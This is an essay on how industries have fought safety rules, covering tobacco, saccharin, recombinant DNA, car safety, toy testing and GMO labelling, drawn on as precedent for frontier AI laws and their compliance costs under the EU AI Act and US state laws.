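Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different organisms, and the scientists who developed them were the first to warn about them. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread. In 1974, they voluntarily halted some of their experiments at the urging of the biochemist Paul Berg, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for experiments with a higher estimated risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that included many of these precautions. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, met to debate a total ban, which would have covered Harvard and MIT.

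The guidelines applied only to researchers with government grants. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, critics such as the Harvard biologist George Wald said that companies could therefore do as they liked and that some pioneers of the technique sat on corporate boards. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

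Universities and scientists led the opposition because the industry was still very small. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, made their main argument in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977). She said the precautions were going ahead "in the absence of any demonstration that hazardous organisms can indeed result". Her wording closely resembles the tobacco companies' "no proof", but she had publicly raised the risk herself and was describing precautions that her colleagues already followed.

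Bills to extend the NIH guidelines to everyone were still before both houses in June 1978, and Congress passed none of them. Hardly anyone objected to the safety standards themselves, but opponents found plenty to dispute in the bills' detailed provisions, mostly about how to administer the standards. Meanwhile laboratories gained experience, and tests suggested that the weakened bacteria they used would survive poorly outside. The NIH relaxed its rules as the feared dangers "failed to materialize" (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015). By the early 1980s, within about eight years of the first warning, few restrictions remained on ordinary experiments. The episode probably delayed research by at most two or three years.

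A clean record under strict precautions could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was little to prevent. The years after the rules were relaxed are better evidence, because researchers ran far more experiments and no such disaster followed. When a journalist asked Berg in 1977 whether the pause had been right, he said it was right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

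### Saccharin

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin after Canadian studies found bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of it. The agency said it had no choice, because a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, barred any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* notes that Canada announced a ban the same day but still allowed another sweetener, cyclamate. The United States had already banned cyclamate, so a saccharin ban would have left Americans with no widely available low-calorie sweetener.

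The industry, led by a trade association called the Calorie Control Council, replied that the doses were absurd. By common estimates, a person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. Many dieters and diabetics agreed with the industry. In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder but not in prepared food and drinks. Congress was not satisfied, and in November it passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required a cancer warning on products. Congress then kept renewing the moratorium.

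Legislators acted on public demand, years before the science supported them. Researchers later found that the tumours depended on features of male rats and on very high doses of the sodium salt, and that sodium salts of vitamin C and citric acid had similar effects, according to Diabetic Gourmet's *Saccharin*. The FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. The industry council then asked the government to take saccharin off its list of carcinogens. An expert board voted 4 to 3 against this in 1997, but the government removed saccharin in 2000. Congress repealed the warning label the same year, 23 years after the proposed ban. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *“Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted”* called the removal a serious mistake, citing other animal tumours and a human study by the National Cancer Institute. Reason's *Saccharin Saga* reported that the Environmental Protection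 Agency later agreed that saccharin was not hazardous. The industry was right on the balance of evidence, though some experts still disagreed in 2000.

### Telling delay from vindication

| Case | Warning | Decision | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950 article in JAMA | 1998 settlement | 48 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 conference | 1996 ban for road vehicles | 71 |
| CFCs | 1974 hypothesis | 1987 treaty | 13 |
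| Recombinant DNA | 1974 pause | Relaxed rules by the early 1980s | About 8 |
| Saccharin | 1977 proposed ban | 2000 repeal of the warning label | 23 |

In all five cases, opponents of regulation said nobody had proved any harm, so an industry's saying this is very weak evidence that the danger isn't real. Suppose half of all warnings are correct, and industries call the risk unproven in 90% of cases where the warning is correct and in every case where it is wrong. An industry's claim that the risk is unproven would then lower the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 47%.

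Internal documents can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough search of company files would turn up a private admission of harm in 40% of cases where the danger is real and 2% of cases where it isn't. Finding an admission would raise the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 95%, while finding none would lower it only to 38%. This illustrates why the tobacco papers mattered so much. The papers also changed the legal question, because a company that denies what its own scientists have found may be committing fraud rather than just being careless.

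It also matters who looks for the evidence. The industry and laboratories it paid dominated research on leaded petrol for decades, and the cigarette makers' committee mostly avoided the subject it was supposed to study. Early warnings about recombinant DNA weakened because scientists, including some who had given the warnings, kept testing and changed their minds. Researchers outside the CFC industry found the ozone hole. A demand for more evidence is easier to believe when the people making it fund research they do not control and say beforehand what result would change their position. DuPont said in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed they were harmful, but it never defined the term. Philip Morris executives repeatedly promised that the company would stop selling a harmful product, but it never did.

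Substitutes affected how long an industry resisted. DuPont could sell other chemicals to the same customers, and refiners could make petrol without lead. But a cigarette company that accepted the evidence would have conceded that its main business killed people. The public had no substitute for saccharin, so voters sided with the industry.

Companies can also break with the rest of their industry, as Liggett did with its documents. Carmakers needed unleaded fuel, which put them in conflict with the makers of the lead additive. The cigarette companies seem to have understood this danger in 1953, when their publicists asked them not to compete on safety. A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have been telling the public that the others' were dangerous.

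We cannot estimate from five hand-picked cases how often industries are right. The famous cases are mostly ones the industry lost, because lawsuits produced documents that historians could use. When a feared harm never appears, few people sue and internal documents usually stay confidential, so we don't know what saccharin's makers said in private. Research on the subject has the same bias. *The science of spin* (2021) defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts", and its examples include asbestos, opioids and brain injuries in American football. That definition is reasonable for studying deception, but it leaves out every industry whose doubts proved correct. A reliable estimate would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were correct.

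### The comparison between AI and tobacco

The comparison with tobacco in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* rests on real similarities. AI developers hold test results that outsiders cannot see, pay for much of the research on their own products' safety, and profit from every month that a rule does not apply.

The main difference is that leading AI companies have warned about the risks of their own technology, while cigarette makers denied for more than 40 years that their product caused disease. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading labs also publish warnings about their own models. In this respect AI is closer to recombinant DNA, whose inventors gave the first warning, which turned out to be largely mistaken. Those who call the danger from AI exaggerated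 include investors and officials who do not train frontier models.

A company that publishes warnings could still conceal risks, though. It could speak openly about what future models might do while playing down a fault in the one it is selling. The Frank Statement also expressed deep concern for public health and promised to cooperate with those who protect it.

The evidence is also different, because by 1950 researchers could study people who already had lung cancer, whereas the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address have not happened. The CFC dispute of the 1970s is therefore a better guide to whether regulators should wait for more evidence. DuPont's case for delay was reasonable if the damage would be slow and research would give an answer before it became serious, but the damage turned out not to be slow. The case for waiting on AI similarly assumes that smaller accidents will come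 before a catastrophe and leave enough time to respond.

The tobacco comparison would be much stronger if a developer's files showed that it had found a specific danger and then publicly denied it. Such files from tobacco companies came out only through a theft and a wave of lawsuits, four decades after the first denials. Incident reports and outside audits could expose similar evidence about AI companies much sooner, which is a reason to watch how the companies lobby on requirements for both.

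## Industries that fought over competition and over who regulates

In other disputes, the sides argued more about who would profit from a rule, or which level of government would write it, than about whether a danger was real. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules only large companies can afford has close precedents in disputes over cigarettes and toys. The attempts to override state AI laws have precedents in disputes over seat belts, smoking bans and food labels.

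### Philip Morris and federal tobacco regulation

In the early 2000s Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, asked Congress to let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Under the bill, the agency could set standards for tobacco products, restrict their marketing and decide whether new ones could be sold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, lawmakers negotiated at length to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. The Senate passed a version in 2004 but the House rejected it, and the bill became law only in June 2009.

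Philip Morris was at first the only major cigarette company to support the bill. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. By 2007 some opponents had named it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume*. They argued that companies need advertising to win customers from the market leader, so limiting it would keep market shares as they were. When the law passed, Philip Morris had about 51% of the market, Reynolds less than 30% and Lorillard about 10%, according to CStore Decisions' *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009).

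The argument was reasonable. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* compared countries and found that advertising bans increase market concentration. The 2009 law also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without the approval that new ones needed.

Philip Morris had other motives too. The company's own lawyer said in 2004 that supporting the bill would improve its reputation. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) describes market research in which 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks quoted a 1998 company paper that would have made it the government's job to keep smokers informed of the "inherent" risks of smoking, and read this as an attempt to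 shift legal liability away from the manufacturers. All three were critics of the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against it.

The bill's opponents were largely right about why Philip Morris supported it, but they lost. Health groups had wanted FDA regulation for their own reasons and, as Glantz and colleagues explained, believed they could get it only by compromising with the company. Many of the opponents also sold cigarettes, which probably hurt their case. Matt Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said that responsible companies would not face much higher costs and that "It's not a question of large or small", according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations*.

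Their prediction about the market was less accurate. Altria (2010), the parent company of Philip Morris, put its share of US cigarette sales at 50.9% in 2008 and 49.9% in 2009. Companies outside the top three had roughly a tenth of the market when the law passed. By mid-2026, discount brands from companies outside the three largest had 16%, according to Altria's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026). The comparison is rough because of mergers and different ways of measuring, but small manufacturers as a group did not lose market share. The market remained concentrated, and *Mapping of US tobacco industry* reports that five companies held 95% of it in 2022.

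The FDA's fees may have helped smaller cigarette makers, because each company pays in proportion to its market share and Altria's Philip Morris pays the most. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says its other compliance costs have never been material in any quarter, though costs that are trivial for Altria could be serious for a small rival.

The stronger barrier was against new kinds of product. By September 2022 the FDA had decided more than 99% of the applications submitted by its deadline. The vast majority were for e-cigarettes and were refused, while cigarettes already on sale in 2007 needed no approval. Many manufacturers sell e-cigarettes without permission, which has weakened the barrier. Altria complains about it because it wants to sell e-cigarettes itself.

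The law banned most flavours in cigarettes and restored the power of states and cities to restrict cigarette advertising. Several of its stronger tools have yet to affect smokers:

- The law required large picture warnings on packets. In August 2025 a federal court threw out the FDA's rule on them in a case that Philip Morris had helped bring, and the agency appealed.
- The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.
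- In the same month the agency proposed a cap on nicotine, which Altria expects to take several more years.

Cigarette sales have fallen a long way since 2009, but it is hard to say how much the law contributed, because state taxes also rose, from an average of 36 cents a packet in 1998 to $2.02 in 2026, and many smokers switched to other nicotine products. Philip Morris gained less from shutting out rivals than Reynolds feared, and more from the agency's slow use of its powers. This is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

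### Mattel and toy testing

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys, many of them for lead paint. Six recalls involved more than 2 million Mattel toys, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*. The next year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which required manufacturers to have independent laboratories test children's products.

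Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a clause that let companies test products in their own government-approved laboratories, according to Reason's *Plastic Politics*. These laboratories had to be "firewalled", with safeguards to stop managers from pressing staff to pass a dangerous toy. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify. Jill Chuckas, who made baby bibs at home in Connecticut, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that Mattel's laboratories "were the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with". Mattel blamed outside vendors for its recalls.

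The Handmade Toy Alliance, which represented small manufacturers, said they had to pay between several hundred and several thousand dollars per item. Like other fixed costs, this was hardest on companies with few sales. Some small companies therefore called the whole law, in Consumerist's words, "a dirty trick by the big toy companies".

The law seems to have come from parents who were frightened by the recalls and put pressure on Congress, not from Mattel. Mattel was the best-known offender and later paid a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban on lead paint. Its lobbying did secure a cheaper way to comply that only very large companies could use, which gave it an advantage over rivals, but that is different from inventing the rule to get one.

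The small companies' complaint changed the law. The commission first postponed most testing by a year. In August 2011, Congress let companies with no more than $1 million in annual sales skip some of the independent tests for products made in batches of up to 7,500, though not the tests for lead paint or small parts. Two months later the commission approved permanent testing rules for everyone else, and *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (Adler, 2011) defended them as what Congress intended. Exempting the smallest firms answered most of the objection about competition while keeping the rule, much as revenue thresholds do in AI laws.

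Mattel's privilege also became less exclusive. In 2010 the commission approved four more firewalled laboratories by a vote of 5 to 0, and by then it had recognised nearly 250 independent ones, according to the CPSC. Competition among laboratories should have kept testing prices down. There is little good evidence on how many small toymakers closed because of the law or whether Mattel gained sales from it. Mattel had no lead recalls between 2007 and late 2009, but that period is too short to credit the testing, especially as the company had strong reason to be careful after 2007.

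### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed deaths and injuries on the design of cars more than on bad drivers. General Motors hired private detectives to search his personal life for something that would discredit him. In March 1966 a Senate subcommittee led by Abraham Ribicoff questioned the company's head, James Roche, who admitted the scheme and apologised, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Daugherty writes that Nader was on the network news that evening and on front pages the next morning. He sued for invasion of privacy, and GM paid him $425,000 in 1970.

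By September 1966 the United States had a federal law on vehicle safety standards. The Senate passed its bill 76 to 0 and the House 371 to 0. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress notes that the law was much stricter than the Johnson administration's first proposal.

Congress might well have passed some kind of law even without GM's investigation of Nader, since Ribicoff's subcommittee had begun its hearings in March 1965, almost a year earlier. The scandal more plausibly explains why the law was so strict and why nobody voted against it. It made a little-known critic famous without answering his criticisms of cars. Robert Lutz, a senior GM executive of that period, admitted 50 years later that he disliked both Nader and the book but that there was "definitely a role for government in auto safety".

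### Seat-belt laws as a way to avoid airbags

The 1966 law let federal officials require safer designs, and for two decades carmakers resisted a requirement for automatic restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. *The Case for Some Regulation* describes a meeting at which President Nixon assured two Ford executives that "cost effectiveness is the word". An aide then told the Transportation Secretary to slow down, and in October 1973 the secretary delayed the requirement by two years. The department withdrew it under President Ford. According to a timeline from the LSU Law Center, the department issued a new rule under President Carter, due to start with 1982 models, and revoked it under President Reagan. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the department had not properly explained the reversal.

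Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's Transportation Secretary, responded in July 1984 with an unusual compromise. Her statement, published by the Department of Transportation, required automatic restraints in 10% of new cars from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988 and all from September 1989. But the department would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the US population required seat belt use by April 1, 1989.

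Cars already had seat belts, so state laws requiring people to wear them would cost the manufacturers almost nothing. Executives including Lee Iacocca of Chrysler lobbied state legislators in person. Nader wrote in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, was privately boasting that he would reach two-thirds of the population within a year. Nader was not neutral about GM, but the text of Dole's rule did give the company the incentive he described.

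Many states passed belt laws, but a law counted towards the two-thirds only if it met federal criteria, such as a minimum fine of $25. Legislators often weakened their bills to get them passed. Missouri set a penalty of $5, did not let the police stop drivers just for being unbelted, and gave carmakers no real way to reduce the damages they owed to people who had not worn a belt. Too few of the new laws qualified, and the federal requirement took effect. Manufacturers could still meet it with automatic belts, but in 1991 Congress required airbags for the front seats of all new cars, and that rule took full effect by the late 1990s.

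The carmakers therefore ended up with both kinds of rule. The share of Americans wearing seat belts rose from 13% in 1984 to 79% in 2004, and the government estimated that airbags had saved 15,000 lives by then, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Belts save several times as many lives as airbags, so the industry's campaign may have done more good than the rule it was meant to prevent. Some of the carmakers' objections were also valid, since early airbags killed some children and small adults.

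The industry's resistance gained it time. The Carter rule would have started with 1982 models, whereas Dole's started with a tenth of 1987 models. But the industry failed to avoid airbags, largely because Dole had made the federal requirement the default. It would take effect on schedule unless the industry won in dozens of legislatures, and any one of them could disqualify its own law with a small amendment.

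### State laws against local smoking rules

Cigarette companies mostly wanted regulatory decisions made at a higher level of government. In July 1963, six months before the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the public relations director of Brown & Williamson wrote that the industry was in a "grave crisis". The law Congress passed in 1965 was milder than he feared. It required a health warning on cigarette packets and barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising.

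The ban on state and local advertising rules lasted 44 years, until the 2009 law repealed it. Glantz and colleagues argue that the 1965 outcome favored the companies in the long run, because the warning also let them argue in court that smokers knew the risk. They see a similar pattern in the 1970 deal that took cigarette advertisements off television and radio. The free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run in reply disappeared too.

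When cities began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces, the tobacco industry turned to state legislatures. A state law could set a weak standard and preempt local rules, meaning that cities could not pass stricter ones. More than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s, and 23 still did in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*.

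States have often adopted tobacco rules only after enough of their communities had done so, as *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* points out. By blocking the first local rules, companies could therefore also prevent a later state law. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* compared states as of the end of 2001, when none had a comprehensive smoke-free law. States with preemption had fewer local ordinances, a smaller proportion of indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces, and less support for such policies among smokers. These differences may partly have led to preemption rather than resulted from it, since a legislature is more likely to preempt local rules where smoking restrictions are already unpopular, although the researchers tried to adjust for other differences between states.

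Two exceptions show that the level of government doesn't determine the outcome. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and extended the ban over the next 12 years, despite strong industry opposition. While the companies held up federal action on cigarettes that cause fires, states used their power to set their own fire-safety standards. The 2009 law left them that power, even though it preempted most other state rules on what goes into a cigarette.

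### Vermont's food labels

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on food with genetically modified ingredients. Legislators had heard from more than 100 people over two years, according to testimony to Congress by Daloz (2015). Trade associations for food manufacturers sued the state a month later, but a federal judge refused to block the law.

The associations had more success in Washington, where they made the patchwork argument that companies could not follow a different labelling rule in every state. Vermont's was the only such law to take effect (Gerrard, 2016, *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law*), so the argument was about laws that other states might adopt. It had some basis, since the judge in the Vermont case had observed that conflicting laws in more states could strengthen a constitutional challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional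 Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* (2015).

In July 2015 the House passed a bill for voluntary labelling of genetically modified food, but it did not become law. Vermont's labelling requirement took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later President Obama signed a compromise that immediately overrode Vermont's requirement. Manufacturers would have to disclose genetically modified ingredients nationwide, but could use text, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The law also displaced Vermont's 2004 rule on labelling seeds, according to VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016). The associations dropped their lawsuit.

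Hahn, Colas and Barcham (2016), in *Congress Passes Mandatory GE Disclosure Legislation to Preempt Vermont Act 120*, called the federal law a major victory for industry. Other lawyers, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Labeling Flying Pig Bacon and Not Much Else (For Now)* (2016), described it as a compromise with something for both sides, though they noted that its definition left out foods that state laws might have covered. Either description can fit, since the federal law was weaker than Vermont's and covered fewer foods, but was stricter than the voluntary scheme that the House had passed a year earlier. It also applied in all 50 states. Without Vermont's law, Congress would probably not have made disclosure compulsory.

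The delay is harder to defend. Federal officials had two years to write the rules, and disclosure became mandatory only on January 1, 2022, according to PolicyRisk's *Bioengineered Food (GMO) Labeling*. For almost five and a half years, companies had no duty to label under either law. The delay probably harmed nobody's health, because most scientists consider the approved foods safe and the dispute was about what shoppers could find out. An equally long gap in a law meant to prevent accidents would matter much more.

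Congress could have avoided the gap by leaving Vermont's law in force until the federal duty began. The 1984 car rule worked roughly that way, since the federal requirement stayed in force until the states had met the conditions for replacing it. The date a preemption bill ends the old rules can therefore matter as much as how strict the new rules are, and the date is easier to check.

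## Predicted and actual costs of safety rules

Opponents of a safety rule often say that it will cost too much or drive companies away. Economists have checked such predictions for several dozen environmental and workplace rules after they took effect. Forecasts of total cost were too high more often than too low, and industry's forecasts tended to be less accurate than regulators'. There are many forecasts for frontier AI laws, but so far almost no measurements of their actual effects.

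### How to check a forecast

Researchers usually compare a forecast of the cost made before the rule with an estimate of what companies spent afterwards. Both figures depend on a guess about what the companies would have spent without the rule, which nobody can observe. If a factory buys a $1 million ventilation system but would have bought a $700,000 one anyway, the rule cost it $300,000. A researcher who assumes it would have bought nothing will report a cost of $1 million.

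*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. A 1999 working paper of the same title counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within 25% of it.

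Forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost per plant or per ton of pollution, were more accurate than forecasts of total cost. Unit cost forecasts from the EPA and OSHA were often accurate, and their errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total cost is unit cost multiplied by the number of units, so a forecast of it can be wrong even when the unit cost is right. If a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, it forecasts a total of $20 million. If only 60 plants comply, the total is $12 million, even though the forecast was right for each plant that complied. The public also gets less protection than the regulator promised. This happened with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, where spending fell far below the forecast mainly because many companies did not fully comply.

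### Vinyl chloride and other workplace rules

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, is a well-known case of a forecast that was much too high. In October 1974 OSHA cut the average exposure allowed over a working day from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry said this was infeasible. OSHA's own consultant largely agreed and put the cost at about $1 billion. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the main industries affected complied within 18 months, and a later survey of companies put their spending at between $228 million and $278 million. The forecast was therefore between 3.6 and 4.4 times too high:

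$1,000 million ÷ $278 million ≈ 3.6

$1,000 million ÷ $228 million ≈ 4.4

Within a year of the rule, companies were using a new process that hardly anyone had foreseen, which reduced exposure and improved production. The $1 billion cost estimate came from the regulator's side, so exaggeration by companies cannot fully explain the error.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined eight OSHA rules. Its comparisons include these five:

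| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion | $228–278 million | New production process |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were modernising to meet foreign competition |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | No more than $20 million | Smelters relied on respirators instead |
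| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went further than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Foundries switched to different resins |

Few of the lead smelters installed the equipment the rule called for, which is why they spent so little and look like the greatest success in the table on cost alone. By 1994, lead levels in the air at most plants still exceeded even the older, looser limit.

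### Industry's forecasts and regulators' forecasts

Industry's cost estimates have a worse record than regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 1980 study of five EPA rules, in which industry overestimated equipment costs for four rules and the agency for three. It also describes a 1997 review by Hart Hodges of 12 rules, which looked mainly at industry forecasts. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. For fuel and vehicle rules, a 2002 comparison found that the EPA's estimates were closer to actual price changes than industry's were.

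The most famous example is the 1990 law that made US power stations cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Companies could trade permits to emit the gas, so the permit price was roughly the cost of removing one more ton. Harrington and colleagues reported that early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 a ton, while permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. The highest estimate was therefore 10 to 20 times the market price. Part of the gap was luck, because railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the rule cut emissions by about two million tons. The equipment that removes the gas also worked better than engineers had expected.

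Companies usually know more about their own plants than regulators do, but they have a reason to give high cost estimates when they oppose a rule. A company that expects a rule to hurt its competitors has a reason to give low ones. Even an honest company may overestimate costs, because it will find some savings only once its engineers start working on the problem.

Costs can also turn out lower than predicted because a forecast of bankruptcies delayed the rule, which gave companies time to find cheaper methods. Harrington and colleagues thought that imposing such a rule immediately would probably have cost nearer to the original estimate. So the fact that costs often turn out lower than predicted is a weaker argument for a law with an early start date than for one that gives companies a few years to prepare.

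### Whether regulators' forecasts are biased

Simpson, who worked at the EPA, argued that a majority of overestimates does not prove bias. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $80 million and a 10% chance of costing $280 million. The expected cost is $100 million, but a forecast of that amount will be too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is unbiased, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

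He therefore ran a regression on 18 rules that had usable figures for total cost. A slope of 1 and an intercept of zero would have indicated no bias. The slope was 0.95, and he could not reject the hypothesis that regulators' forecasts were right on average. With only 18 cases, though, the test could have missed a moderate bias. The individual forecasts were poor, ranging from about a fifth to 11 times the actual cost.

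A larger 2005 review by the White House budget office, which Simpson summarised, also had less one-sided results than the earlier studies. For the 40 rules with comparable figures, 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right.

None of these studies used a random sample. Researchers can include only rules whose costs somebody went back to measure, which excludes any rule that industry defeated. Economists also like to study rules that use markets, such as permit trading. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used markets, and regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. There is also still little evidence. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and found that most dealt with how companies had complied, while only some provided information about unit costs.

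We can be fairly confident that industry forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high, but much less confident that regulators' forecasts are. We can't use either finding to work out how much to discount a forecast for AI rules, which mostly require testing and paperwork instead of new machinery.

### Forecasts for the EU AI Act

The best-known forecast for an AI law is that the EU AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. It comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Its analyst Mueller also wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

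Mueller's numbers drew on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had led for the European Commission. The study's researchers objected strongly in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They wrote that Mueller's forecast seemed to add 17% to all AI spending, whereas their study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and face those costs. Correcting this alone would reduce the forecast from €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

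A few weeks before CEPS published its objections, Mueller wrote in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. He also counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, which Commission staff left out because most AI companies already had one. The two sides disagreed about how many AI systems the rule would cover and what companies would do without it. Studies of older rules have the same two problems.

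The €31 billion forecast covered particular uses of AI, such as grading students, so it is of very little use for estimating costs for frontier models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost for general-purpose models, using a strict draft from the European Parliament. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it allowed about €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of about €1.4 million was 0.07% of an estimated €2 billion investment, compared with 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

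The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it published its assumptions, and some were cautious, such as its use of San Francisco salaries. Its estimate would have to be many times too low for the cost to matter to a leading developer. According to interface, a European think tank, the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time. If 15 companies each released four models a year at €1.4 million per model, they would spend about €85 million a year in total. Mueller forecast that the whole Act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

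The more serious weakness is that The Future Society counted only direct costs. It assumed that internal testing of the largest models would take more than five months. If any of that time delayed a release, the lost sales could far exceed the testers' salaries. A company whose model earns €100 million a month would lose €50 million from a two-week delay, about 35 times the estimated cost of compliance. Older studies have the same gap, since regulators rarely count discouraged investment or the time managers spend on a rule.

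Trade associations do count such losses, but their totals are hard to check. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) put the annual cost to American companies of all EU digital rules, not just the AI Act, at up to $97.6 billion. Only $2.2 billion of that was compliance spending.

### Forecasts for the state laws

The most specific forecast for New York's RAISE Act comes from Will Rinehart of AEI, a free-market think tank, who opposed the bill as burdensome. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000. That is small for the companies the bill covers, at about 0.1% of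 revenue for a company with $500 million.

A language model's guess is weak evidence, however. Rinehart had tried the same method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) on a proposed federal reporting rule. The official estimate was 333 hours in the first year, while Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. He concluded from these results that officials systematically underestimate costs, but one of the three estimates was below the official figure, and no actual costs were available to check them against.

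The estimate for New York is also out of date. It covered an earlier version of the bill that required regular outside audits, which the final law does not. Amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law may add little work for developers that already publish reports on their models. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that they can meet one of the reporting duties by including the information in those reports.

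Measurements will take time:

- California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), but nobody appears to have published what companies have spent on it. Forecasts for the earlier SB 1047 are no substitute, because Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* shows that the new law dropped annual audits and other duties.
- New York will not enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.
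- Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of that duty.

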